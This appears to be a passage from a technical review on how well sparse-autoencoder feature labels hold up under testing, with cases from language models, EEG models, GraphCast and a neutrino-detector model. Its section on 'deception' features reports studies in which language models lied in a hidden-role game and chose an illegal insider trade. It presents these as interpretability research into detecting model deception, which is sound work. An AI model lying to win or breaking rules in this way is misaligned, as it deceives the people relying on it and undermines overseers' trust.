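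The main test used an autoencoder with about a million features from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the language model Gemma 2. Of 1,347 features whose written descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Ten passages per feature is a small sample, but chance can't explain most of these low scores. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.87, around the average for autoencoders of this size, only about seven of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or less.

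The new passages might have been poor imitations, so annotators compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, versus 83% of passages that did activate it.

These 82 features are only 6% of those with good descriptions, though Tian and colleagues call them "many". The true share could be higher or lower, because they left out about four fifths of the features they sampled. Some were too rare, and others stopped firing when the passage was shortened. Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature can fire in place of a general one. For example, a "mathematics" feature may not fire on algebra because an "algebra" feature fires instead,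 which makes the label "mathematics" too broad.

A feature can also fire on every new example for the wrong reason. Language models often write "wait" when they abandon one line of reasoning and try another, so a feature that responds to the word will look like a feature for backtracking. Testing on new passages won't reveal the mistake if the word and the backtracking keep occurring together. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated them by editing passages. They removed words like "wait" from some but kept the change of plan, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". In others, they kept the words but removed the reasoning, as in "Please wait by the entrance".

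Researchers compared ordinary autoencoders, which encode one token at a time, with autoencoders that encode the average activity over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. For each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, they chose the best feature on one part of the data and checked it on a second part. They then tested it on new passages without changing the feature or its cutoff.

With the telltale words removed, the backtracking feature of one passage-level autoencoder still detected 66% of cases, while those of both token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%. Yet on the unedited passages, a token-level autoencoder had the highest detection rate across the five kinds of reasoning. A test on new but unedited text would therefore have given the best score to an autoencoder whose backtracking feature depended almost entirely on particular words.

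The token-level features may still be good ones, and "the word *wait*" might be an accurate label for one of them. Wang and colleagues tested only one chosen feature per autoencoder for each kind of reasoning, so the result also doesn't rule out that the network represents backtracking at single tokens.

### Features labelled "deception"

The same two edits are useful for deception. A feature for the topic of deception would fire on a news report about fraud, which is full of words about lying but may contain no lie. It would not fire on a calm false statement that contains no such words.

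DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked for such features during lies in a hidden-role game. The language model reads a transcript in which it secretly leads one side and will win if the other players elect it president. Those players demand to know which side it is on. All 38 models the team tested lied at least once.

The team then examined Gemma Scope features that already had automatic labels. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one feature, labelled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. It may simply respond to the hidden roles, which an honest player would have too.

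The team also steered more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, using features and labels from the company Goodfire. In a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs, the model, playing the leader of the slugs, still claimed to be a snail even with the features at their lowest setting. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas, so steering worked for an ordinary topic. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that either the labels are inaccurate or the network spreads strategic lying over many features.

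Another possible explanation is that bluffing in a game is different from trying to mislead a user, so a feature for misleading users could correctly stay inactive. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and that winning is its only concern. The evidence is also thin, with 2 to 30 trials per model and some records lost. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

In a second experiment, the team ignored the labels and compared the activations for 149 prompts about insider trading. Responses that made the illegal trade formed a separate cluster from refusals. But the most distinctive features included "trade execution code patterns" and "quantity fields in structured data", which suggests these features may reflect the trade order rather than the decision to break the rules. The team built all 149 prompts by recombining phrases from one earlier scenario, so the prompts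 are closer to a single event than to 149 independent ones.

Sparse features have shown little advantage in other attempts to detect deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tested classifiers on several types of lie, and in most cases those using Gemma 2's sparse features did about as well as those using its full internal activity, or slightly worse. These classifiers combine many features, so even a good score would not validate any single feature's label.

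A forum post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, reports features that distinguish the two in a modified Llama 3.3 70B. The difference disappeared on another dataset about a different kind of misbehaviour. The author takes this as a sign that the features are specific to concealment, but features tied to the wording of the first dataset would give the same result. Testing the features on a second dataset about concealment could distinguish these explanations. The difference also disappeared when the author included the whole conversation. The author describes the labels as correlations, not mechanisms.

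Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, reach a more favourable conclusion about deception labels. They also used Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's features. They prompted the model to focus on its own focus, then asked whether it was conscious. The answer was yes in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed several features related to deception and role-play, and in 16% when they amplified those features.

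Nobody knows whether the model is conscious, so its replies to that question can't show whether the features concern honesty. Berg and colleagues therefore applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and suppression gave the higher score in 28 of 29 categories. Berg and colleagues suggest that the features belong to a general "honesty axis", and that the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious.

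However, TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true, and a model that repeats a popular myth may be mistaken without being deceptive. Comparing suppression with amplification also doesn't show which of the two changed the score, since strong amplification could make the answers worse. Berg and colleagues consider whether suppression weakens the model's training to deny being conscious. They argue against this because the same steering produced no claims of consciousness after other prompts and had little effect on violent, sexual or political content. They accept that they can't rule it out, and that the model may be imitating human descriptions of experience without treating this as role-play.

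The disagreement between the two steering studies is informative because both used a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" in the same model. Changing it altered what the model said about its own experience in one study, but didn't stop the model from lying in the game in the other. The feature might affect how the model describes itself, which would fit both results, but "deception" would then be a poor label. Running both tasks with the same features at the same strengths would allow a better comparison. This has become harder because Goodfire has retired its demo interface and programming interface, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. DeLeeuw and colleagues were able to download the autoencoder, but not the labels.

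Any such comparison also needs to show that steering unrelated features has less effect. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) does this for transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, by repeating each test with random groups of the same number of features. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) shows how much this can matter, although it steers with single directions and not with sparse features. Its unmodified model averaged a score of 6.2 for made-up information. Subtracting a direction derived from prompts that told the model to lie reduced this to 3.7, which is within the range of 3.1 to 11.8 produced by six random directions of the same strength. At two thirds of the strength, the deception direction gave 1.3, well below the random range of 4.1 to 10.5.

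## Interventions on the input and on the feature

Experiments can separate two properties that keep occurring together, which tests on new events can't do. Researchers can edit the input, for example by filtering one rhythm out of a brain recording, and measure how the feature's activation changes. This tests what the feature responds to, so it can support a claim of selectivity. They can also leave the input unchanged, alter the feature's activation by ablation or steering, and measure how the model's output changes. This tests the claim that the model uses the feature. A claim of association, the weakest of the three, needs no experiment.

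### Removing a rhythm from brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The alpha band is the part of this signal between 8 and 12 cycles per second (Hz). *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026) shows how labelling a feature "alpha" can be a mistake even if removing this band from a recording changes the feature's activation.

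Researchers studied three models: CBraMod and REVE, which were trained on EEG, and DINOv3, an image model that received each recording as a picture. They ran each model on three datasets and trained separate autoencoders on early, middle and late layers, giving 27 configurations. In each one, they removed the alpha band and, as a control, an equally wide band at 30 to 34 Hz. They measured how much each feature's firing rate changed, averaged the size of the change over all features, and divided the alpha average by the control average.

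The average ratio was 7.33, and it was above 1 in all 27 configurations. But EEG signals are stronger at low frequencies, so removing alpha also changed the recording 3.4 to 8.3 times as much as removing the control band, depending on the dataset. Features that respond to any disturbance of the signal would produce a high ratio too.

Cao and colleagues therefore made the two edits equally large in every recording. If x is the original signal and x′ the edited one, the distortion is

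D = ‖x − x′‖² / ‖x‖²

They weakened the larger edit by blending the edited input x′ with the original x, giving (1 − λ)x + λx′. This multiplies the difference from the original by λ and the distortion by λ², so the two edits distort the input equally when λ is the square root of the ratio of the smaller distortion to the larger. If removing alpha gives a distortion of 0.36 and removing the control band gives 0.01, then λ = √(0.01 / 0.36) = 1/6, and the alpha band loses a sixth of its amplitude.

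With equal distortion, the average ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42. The median was 1.24, and the ratio was still above 1 in 19 of the 27 configurations.

| Model | Average ratio after matching | Configurations above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| REVE | 1.81 | 9 of 9 |
| CBraMod | 1.41 | 7 of 9 |
| DINOv3 | 1.02 | 3 of 9 |

It makes sense that the image model shows the least preference for alpha, but its autoencoders also differed in size on two of the datasets. The 27 configurations aren't independent because they share three datasets whose test recordings come from 2, 4 and 15 people.

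The remaining preference also depends on what counts as an equally large edit. In one dataset the typical weight was 0.12, which leaves the alpha band with 88% of its amplitude and so removes about 23% of its power (1 − 0.88²). Fully removing alpha took away 57 times as much power as the control edit, so the weakened version still removes about 13 times as much. A feature that follows the signal's total power would still seem to prefer alpha. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their matching doesn't equalise power. When they instead divided the original responses by the power removed, the average ratio was 0.28, and no configuration was above 1.

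The ratio is also weak evidence about any single feature. Each autoencoder allows exactly 32 active features at a time, so when one becomes inactive, another replaces it, and the average change may partly reflect this replacement.

To look for individual alpha features, Cao and colleagues ran a separate test with six frequency bands and picked the features that responded most selectively to the removal of alpha. They then correlated these features with alpha's share of the signal's power in unedited recordings. The average correlation was −0.073, and it was negative in 23 of the 27 configurations, whereas simple alpha detectors would have strong positive correlations. The average absolute correlation was 0.143, compared with 0.101 for other features that were active equally often. The selected features therefore correlate slightly more strongly with alpha than the others do, but some rise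 with it and others fall. Features for short bursts of alpha, or for alpha in one part of the head, could score low on this measure and still be alpha features. However, the six-band test used edits at full strength, so some features may have qualified only because removing alpha changed the signal more than removing other bands did.

Cao and colleagues summarise their position in a map from types of evidence to the claims they support.

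| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | Result in the EEG study |
|---|---|---|
| Features change after the edit | Sensitivity to that edit | Found |
| Features change more than after one control edit of equal size | Relative sensitivity | Found on average |
| Features change more than after many different edits of equal size | Specificity to alpha | Not tested |
| Activations vary with alpha power in unedited recordings | Association | Weak, with mixed signs |

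The third row is closest to selectivity, but a single control band can't establish it. No single row is enough to justify calling something an "alpha feature". The map doesn't show whether the model uses the feature, and nobody has yet tried the map on features whose meaning is known in advance.

### Inserting the telltale words

Edits to text raise the same problem, but their size is harder to measure. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) started with features that are much more active on written-out reasoning than on ordinary web text, a kind that other researchers had called "reasoning features". For each of several models and layers, they took the top 100 features and found the words that activated each one most strongly. They then inserted a few of these words into passages of ordinary text.

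This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest result. With a stricter threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, the range is 23% to 66%. They compared the edited passages with unedited ones, not with passages that had the same number of unrelated words inserted, which would be the equivalent of Cao and colleagues' control band.

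Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted words. Gemini guessed what each feature responds to, then wrote passages that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. It had up to ten attempts and received the measured activations as feedback. None of the 248 features met the criteria for a reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down".

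A search this persistent might also find exceptions to good labels. Running it on features with an uncontroversial meaning, such as Arabic script, would show how often that happens. Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict, and note that information about reasoning could be spread over many features, with no single feature tracking it.

### A perfect correlation with no effect

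A feature may respond to exactly the right thing and still have no influence on the output. Suppose a forecasting model represents both trading volume and volatility, which have always been equal in the data. The model sets the width of its forecast range equal to volatility and does not use volume.

| Day | Volume | Volatility | Width of range | Width after setting volume to 0 | Width after setting volatility to 0 |
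|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A feature for volume has a correlation of 1 with the width of the range, yet ablating it does nothing. The feature for volatility has the same correlation and controls the width completely. More days like these wouldn't help to tell the two apart, and neither would a better score. A model that uses volume, or the average of the two, would also have produced exactly the same forecasts. (If the two quantities really never separated, an autoencoder would probably learn one feature for both. In practice, they would differ often enough for it to learn two, but the correlations would remain close to 1.)

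Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take all the directions in which the observed activity vectors differ from one another, and call the space they span V. In the example, V is the line along which volume and volatility rise together. Let F(x) be the output for activity x, let x₁ be one of the observed vectors, and let ζ be any direction at right angles to V. Now consider a second model:

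F′(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

For any observed x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so its product with ζ is zero and the two models have identical outputs. But if an edit Δ moves the activity partly outside V, its effects in the two models differ by ζ·Δ. We can give the edit any effect in the second model, positive or negative, by pointing ζ along the part of Δ outside V and changing ζ's length. Correlations, significance tests and probes use only the observed activity and outputs, so they have the same values for both models and can't determine the edit's effect.

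This matters most when there are few data points relative to the length of the activity vector. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of eleven or fewer, with vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside V. More prompts would reduce that share. The proof also covers only what can be learned from observation, and anyone who has the model can instead run the edit or calculate its approximate effect.

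### Probes and gradients

The calculation uses the gradient, which gives the change in output for a very small change in each number in the activity vector. Multiplying the gradient by the edit and averaging over inputs gives a predicted effect, α. A probe gives a different prediction, ρ. Here the probe is a regression line that predicts the output from the feature's activation, and ρ is its slope multiplied by the average change in activation. Guo and colleagues show that the difference between the two predictions is exactly

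ρ − α = s + c − e

| Term | Source of the difference | Simple case |
|---|---|---|
| s, the Stein residual | The slope across different inputs differs from the average slope at each input | The output is x³ and x is −1 or 1. The line through both points has a slope of 1, but the curve's slope at each point is 3. |
| c, the omitted-variable term | Other quantities usually move with the feature, but the edit doesn't move them | Volume usually rises with volatility, but an edit to volume leaves volatility unchanged. |
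| e, the edit–gradient covariance | The size of the edit varies along with the model's sensitivity | The output is x²/4, x is 0 or 2, and the ablation sets x to 0. |

The third case also shows that gradients can mispredict the effect of a large edit. When x is 2, the gradient is 1 and the edit is −2, so the predicted change in the output is −2. When x is 0, the predicted change is 0, so the average predicted change is −1. The output actually falls from 1 to 0 when x is 2 and stays the same when x is 0, an average change of −0.5, which is exactly what the probe predicts. The equation therefore explains why probes and gradients disagree, but it doesn't show which of them is right about a large edit.

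In Guo and colleagues' experiments, gradients usually predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the probe did. They tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. When ablating a single feature changed the probability of the correct answer, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The probe did so in 17% to 35% of cases.

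The probe scores below the 50% expected by chance mainly because it reads the feature's activation only at the last token, and many features fire only earlier in the prompt. For these features it predicts no change, which counts as a wrong answer. Averaging the activation over all the tokens almost eliminated this problem. But the direction of the effect predicted by the averaged probes still differed from the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases, and the predicted effects were typically 3 to 18 times as large as the gradient's.

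For one prompt, "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that uses only activations and outputs had selected 39 features as important for this kind of question. Ablating the top feature changed the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, though this edit was a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes fairly accurately. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards, using a rule that required the gradient method to do better on the task, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

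Gradients predict an edit's effect less reliably as the edit gets larger. On a similar prompt about Italy, the gradient predicted that removing a set of ten features would make the right answer more likely, but removing them made it less likely. This happened with both sets tested. When Guo and colleagues steered by five times a feature's highest activation, the predicted effect was off by more than half for about two thirds to three quarters of the selected features.

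The effect of ablating a feature depends on how active it is as well as on its gradient, because a feature with a steep gradient can be inactive, leaving nothing to remove. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to answer deceptively about whether each was true. Ablating the 16 features ranked highest by gradient alone changed only 5.4% of the answers. Ablating the 16 features closest in direction to a probe for truth changed 6.1%, but ablating features that ranked high on both lists changed 12.1%. Ablating this last group removed 5.7% of the activity vector's length, compared with 13.9% for the features closest to the probe, so a larger edit doesn't explain its greater effect.

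### Features that stay silent when their concept is present

Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, so it makes sense to check first whether the feature fires when its concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* does this in a toy network that compresses 32 known concepts into 8 numbers and represents 22 of them well. Its author trained two autoencoders on the network and matched each concept to the feature with the most similar direction. The better autoencoder had 4 features active at a time, while the other had 13, far too many for inputs that contain 1.6 concepts on average. The author then presented each concept alone in 500 inputs.

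In the degraded autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched features never fired for their concept, compared with only two in the better one. The abstract describes all 17 as successful matches, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but the main text identifies only one that reached this level. Most of the 17 were probably poor matches. In a later run with new training, 18 of the 22 matches in the degraded autoencoder reached 0.90, and three of those 18 (17%) never fired. This is a fairer estimate of how often a feature with a well-matched direction never fires for its concept.

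The silent features in the better autoencoder had nearly perfect matches, with similarities above 0.999. The network represented some pairs of concepts as opposite ends of the same direction, and the autoencoder learned one feature for each pair. That feature fires for the concept at the positive end, but its score for the other concept is negative, so the autoencoder sets it to zero. A similarity measure that ignores the sign still counts the feature as a match for both concepts.

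Ablating such a feature doesn't affect the second concept, but steering the feature in the negative direction does. In one case, steering moved the second concept's output 310 times as much as the average for other concepts. The direction can therefore be used to control the second concept even though the feature's activation can't be used to detect it.

The test was also run on GPT-2, with 83 concepts and a looser similarity limit of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of the seven features never fired. These numbers are too small to estimate a rate for real language models.

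### Strengthening storms in GraphCast

Steering can also be used to try to correct a model's mistakes. GraphCast tends to underestimate rapid strengthening in cyclones. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) tried to fix this with features from one of MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoders. They labelled the features by comparing them with weather data. One was associated with rising air (convection) and another with rotation near the surface (low-level vorticity).

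For each storm, they estimated a normal activation from days without storms at the same place and time of year, and scaled only the excess:

new activation = f + (α − 1) × max(f − f_normal, 0)

If the activation is 5 and the normal level is 1, then α = 2 gives 9 and α = 0 gives 1. Gu and Last applied this scaling within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position at every six-hour step of a four-day forecast. They tested seven storms, including Hurricanes Ida and Wilma. Stronger storms have lower central pressure. They measured error as the typical difference between the forecast's central pressure and the value in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

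Setting the convection feature to its normal level weakened the storms by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa), and doing the same with the vorticity feature weakened them by 3.0 hPa. Control features with similar firing rates worldwide changed the storms by less than 0.1 hPa. But inside the storms, these controls fired at only about 2% of the level of the group of convection features, so there was almost no activation to remove. Edits of the same size in random directions would be a better control, but Gu and Last ran these only for the convection group, not for the vorticity feature.

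Amplifying the features reduced the pressure error by a median of 51% for convection and 42% for vorticity with the best scaling for each storm. Gu and Last tried five values of α above 1 and picked the best after comparing the forecasts with ERA5. If no value helps, the best choice is to leave the forecast unchanged, so even a useless feature can't score below zero on this measure. To correct for this, they also chose each storm's scaling using only the other six storms. The next table includes median reductions calculated from their individual results.

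| Choice of scaling | Convection: median error | Convection: median reduction | Vorticity: median error | Vorticity: median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified forecast | 6.40 hPa | 0% | 6.51 hPa | 0% |
| Best for each storm | 2.37 hPa | 51% | 2.54 hPa | 42% |
| Best for the other six storms | 7.43 hPa | 11% | 2.54 hPa | 42% |

For convection, most of the apparent gain comes from choosing the best scaling for each storm. With scalings chosen on other storms, five forecasts improved slightly, but two became much worse. Haishen's error rose from 4.87 to 12.88 hPa and Haiyan's from 1.81 to 7.54 hPa, which is why the median error is higher than with no steering. The vorticity result hardly depends on the choice of scaling, because α = 3, the largest value tested, improved all seven forecasts.

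Gu and Last also amplified the three convection features as a group on five Southern Hemisphere storms, with α = 2. Four forecasts improved by 5% to 70%, and one became 9% worse. This is better evidence for convection than the 51% result, although it covers few storms and does not test the features separately.

Even the vorticity result doesn't confirm the label. All seven storms strengthened rapidly, and GraphCast's forecasts of such storms are too weak, so any edit that deepens storms would tend to help. Correcting each storm's forecast by the average pressure error of the other six reduced the median error to 2.28 hPa, slightly better than steering. Amplifying the vorticity feature in storms whose strength GraphCast forecasts correctly would be more informative. If those forecasts became too strong, the feature would be a general control for storm strength rather than a correction of a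 model error. ERA5 also understates the strength of these storms, with central pressures more than 40 hPa above the best measurements, so a smaller error means only closer agreement with ERA5.

### Large effects, missing effects and unnatural activity

A feature can have a large effect on a forecast without corresponding to anything in the weather. When Gu and Last rotated GraphCast's input around the globe, moving every weather pattern to a different longitude, six features kept firing at the same points of the model's mesh, which shows that they follow the mesh rather than the weather. Ablating one of these features raised the two-day forecast error for a standard measure of the upper atmosphere by 19%, while ablating a feature that covered a similar area had almost no effect. Without the rotation test, someone might have concluded from the ablation that the feature represented an important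 weather pattern.

The effect may also fit a different label. The features that Tiwari and colleagues removed ranked high for alignment with a truth probe, which suggests the label "truth". In one test of 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Part of this imbalance arises because the model had answered "True" 710 times, but 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. The features may therefore push the model towards the word "True" whether or not the statement is true. Rewording the question so that the model answers "False" to accept a statement would test this.

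Removing a feature may have no effect even if the model uses it. Suppose the width of a forecast range equals the larger of two volatility features, and both are at 3. Removing either one leaves the width at 3, but removing both reduces it to 0. Testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that the model uses neither. A test can also miss an effect because its inputs don't activate the feature, or because the researchers measured the wrong output, such as the forecast's average when the feature affects its width.

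Edits can also create activity that never occurs naturally, and a model's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B by adding twice a feature's highest activation. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% for one feature and to 20.2% for another. They describe the steering results overall as minimal changes or degradations, but these are large drops. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had probably often stopped giving usable answers. The result doesn't show whether the features are related to reasoning, because adding an equally large vector in a random direction might have done the same damage.

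Ablation can also have this problem, if a feature is never zero when certain others are active. Replacing its activation with the average isn't always better. A feature that is 0 on 98% of inputs and 5 on the rest averages 0.1, a value it never takes. It is more natural to use the feature's activation on a similar input without the concept, as Gu and Last did with days without storms.

Tiwari and colleagues checked for disruption in several ways. After every ablation, each answer was still either "True" or "False". They also measured how much activity each edit removed and how far it shifted the next-token probabilities. These checks rule out gross damage, but a disrupted model can still give answers in the right format.

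## A full validation from start to finish: a neutrino detector model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) tests the same few features with most of these checks, including new events, matched comparisons, retrained autoencoders, edited inputs and interventions. One label passed nearly all of them, but the model's main output did not depend on the feature it described.

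### The detector and the model

Neutrinos are almost massless particles that rarely interact with anything. When one interacts with ice, it produces charged particles that give off a flash of Cherenkov light. The IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects these flashes with 5,160 sensors on 86 vertical strings, frozen into a cubic kilometre of ice. According to IceCube's *Detector* page, computers on the surface use the pattern of light to work out the direction and energy of the particles.

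PolarBERT is a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, that reads a list of light pulses instead of words. Each pulse has a time, a charge (roughly, how much light the sensor received), a sensor number and an auxiliary flag. The flag marks pulses that no neighbouring sensor on the same string confirmed within a microsecond, so they are more likely to be noise. *PolarBERT, a foundation model for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (Timiryasov, Tastet and Ruchayskiy, 2025) describes training the model on 100 million simulated events. The events were simulated because only the IceCube collaboration can publish studies of the real data. PolarBERT first learned to fill in hidden sensor numbers and predict an event's total charge, and was then trained further to predict the neutrino's direction.

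PolarBERT condenses each event into a vector of 256 numbers. A small network called the direction head turns this vector into a predicted direction and receives no other input, so the model can't get around an edit to the vector. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the vector, with 1,024 features and an average of 16 active per event. They divided one million simulated events into five sets:

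| Share of events | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 75% | Train the autoencoder |
| 10% | Check its reconstructions and choose its settings |
| 7% | Find candidate features |
| 6% | Test the candidates |
| 2% | Intervene on the features |

They chose the autoencoder's settings without using any labels and fixed the rules for each test before running it. Each row is a whole event, so the sets don't share near-copies of the same data, as they would if weather maps were divided at random.

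### Why the feature is called "bright-clean"

An event counts as clean if auxiliary pulses make up less than 5% of its pulses and less than 5% of its charge. In the comparison group, both shares are above 80%. One feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.913 on the set used to find candidates and 0.911 on the test set. The scores are close because each set has about 60,000 events or more, so chance is unlikely to have raised the selected feature's score by much.

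The association alone isn't surprising, because cleanness is calculated from the same pulses that PolarBERT takes as input, and total charge was one of its training targets. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues don't report the same search on an untrained PolarBERT, so the result doesn't show that the model learned to recognise clean events through training. They also test which property of the input the feature follows and whether an output depends on the feature.

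Clean events also tend to be bright, meaning that their total charge is high. To separate the two properties, the team matched clean and auxiliary events on five other variables and recalculated the AUROC. The variables were the number of pulses, the total charge, the number of non-auxiliary pulses, and the two angles of the neutrino's true direction. The lowest AUROC after matching was 0.787, above the required 0.75.

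The paper describes matching on all five variables at once, but an exact match on all five can't have worked. If two events each have 50 pulses, 48 of them non-auxiliary, then both are 4% auxiliary and neither belongs in the comparison group. The paper reports that matching on non-auxiliary pulses left no usable pairs for another feature. The 0.787 therefore probably comes from matching on fewer variables, although the team says the result does compare events of similar brightness.

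They then reversed the comparison and looked only at clean events, comparing bright ones with dim ones.

| Groups compared | Kept similar | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and auxiliary | Nothing | 0.911 |
| Clean and auxiliary | Brightness and other variables | 0.787 |
| Bright and dim | Cleanness | 0.821 |

The second AUROC would be close to 0.5 if the feature followed only brightness, and the third would be close to 0.5 if it followed only cleanness. The team therefore named the feature "bright-clean" instead of naming it after only the property with the higher score.

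Even this name is too narrow, because the feature also fires on many events that aren't clean. Among the 1% of events that activate it most, clean events are 15.4 times as common as they are overall. They can make up at most 100% of that group, so they are at most 1/15.4, or 6.5%, of all events. The feature fires on 13.9% of events, so more than half the events that activate it aren't clean by the study's definition. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because the comparison leaves out events between the two extremes.

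The autoencoder may also have merged two properties that PolarBERT represents separately, as in Chanin and colleagues' toy examples. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tried nine combinations of autoencoder size and sparsity, with up to 2,048 features, and in all nine found a version of the feature that passed the matched tests. They don't report whether the larger autoencoders had separate features for brightness and cleanness.

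### Candidates that failed

The next table gives results for some of the features the team considered as detectors of clean events. All the results come from the set used to find candidates.

| Feature number | AUROC | Lowest AUROC after matching | Enrichment in top 1% | Share of events where it fires | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 ("bright-clean") | 0.913 | 0.818 | 15.4 | 13.9% | Accepted |
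| 1006 | 0.698 | 0.699 | 14.9 | 8.7% | Kept as a secondary feature |
| 751 | 0.631 | 0.550 | 6.1 | 13.4% | Dropped |
| 946 | 0.601 | 0.510 | 15.2 | 1.4% | Dropped |
| 973 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 2.1 | 40.6% | Failed, but studied further |

Feature 946 ranks almost as high as the bright-clean feature by enrichment. Its AUROC of 0.601 is about what a feature would get if it fired on a fifth of clean events and no auxiliary ones. It may be a narrow feature, perhaps for the very brightest clean events. If so, matching would discard most of the events on which it fires, because few auxiliary events are that bright, and its AUROC would fall to about 0.5. Dropping it was reasonable under the study's rules, but the result doesn't show the feature is meaningless.

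Feature 973 failed for a different reason. When the team grouped events by total charge, the feature's average activation rose with brightness almost without exception, giving a trend score of 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. A researcher who saw only these averages would have called it a brightness feature, but across individual events its rank correlation with total charge was only 0.05. Averaging can produce this gap. Suppose the average activation rises from 1.00 to 1.18 over ten brightness groups, while single events vary by about 1 around their group's average. With thousands of events per group, the averages will be almost perfectly ordered, yet the correlation across events will be about 0.06.

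The average activation of 194 features falls steadily as events become more auxiliary, and that of another 135 rises. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues don't count all 329 as detectors of event quality, because most follow the trend only weakly. In the final layer, they accepted only three features: the bright-clean feature, the secondary one and an "auxiliary" feature that fires on noisy, dim events.

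A property missing from this list may still be present elsewhere in the network. No feature in the final layer passed as a detector of an event's depth in the ice; the best had an AUROC of 0.598. But an autoencoder on the second layer had a depth feature with an AUROC of 0.986, which barely changed after matching.

### Retrained autoencoders and edited inputs

The team trained the autoencoder four times from different random starting points and looked for features that had the same function in each run. A feature passed if it met the 0.75 requirement on every matched comparison that could be run.

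| | Autoencoder 1 | Autoencoder 2 | Autoencoder 3 | Autoencoder 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean: AUROC | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.912 | 0.996 |
| Bright-clean: lowest after matching | 0.787 | 0.740 | 0.781 | 0.987 |
| Auxiliary: AUROC | 0.840 | 0.748 | No candidate | 0.753 |
| Auxiliary: lowest after matching | 0.854 | 0.715 | No candidate | 0.731 |

The bright-clean feature passed in three of the four autoencoders and missed by only 0.01 in the other. The auxiliary feature passed only in the first, which supplied the study's main results. That makes it a much weaker finding, although similar features appeared in two of the others. All four autoencoders used the activity of the same PolarBERT, so the repetitions don't show whether a retrained PolarBERT would have these features.

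The team also edited the events and ran them through the network again. Adding artificial auxiliary pulses raised the auxiliary feature's activation and lowered the bright-clean feature's. This is good evidence for the "clean" part of the name, because extra pulses add charge and can't make an event dimmer. Randomly removing pulses lowered the activations of the bright-clean feature and feature 973, and feature 973's activation also followed changes in the charge of every pulse. The paper gives the directions of these changes but not their sizes, and it doesn't report the effect of other edits of similar size, so these results don't establish how selective the features are.

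### One feature, two outputs

For each ablation, the team rebuilt the vector without the chosen features and passed it to the direction head. Rebuilding also discards the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which may have distorted Mishra's results for Chronos, so the team measured this effect separately. Rebuilding the vector with every feature intact moved the predicted direction by 0.65° on average, compared with 56° when they replaced the vector with its average.

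Removing the bright-clean feature raised the error in the model's predicted direction by 0.034°, while removing unrelated features with similar firing rates raised it by 0.024°. Replacing the bright-clean feature's activation in auxiliary events with values from clean ones also had no clear effect. Removing all 194 features that are lower in auxiliary events had no clear effect either, changing the error by −0.02°. Removing random groups of the same size and with similar firing rates raised it by more than 7° on average.

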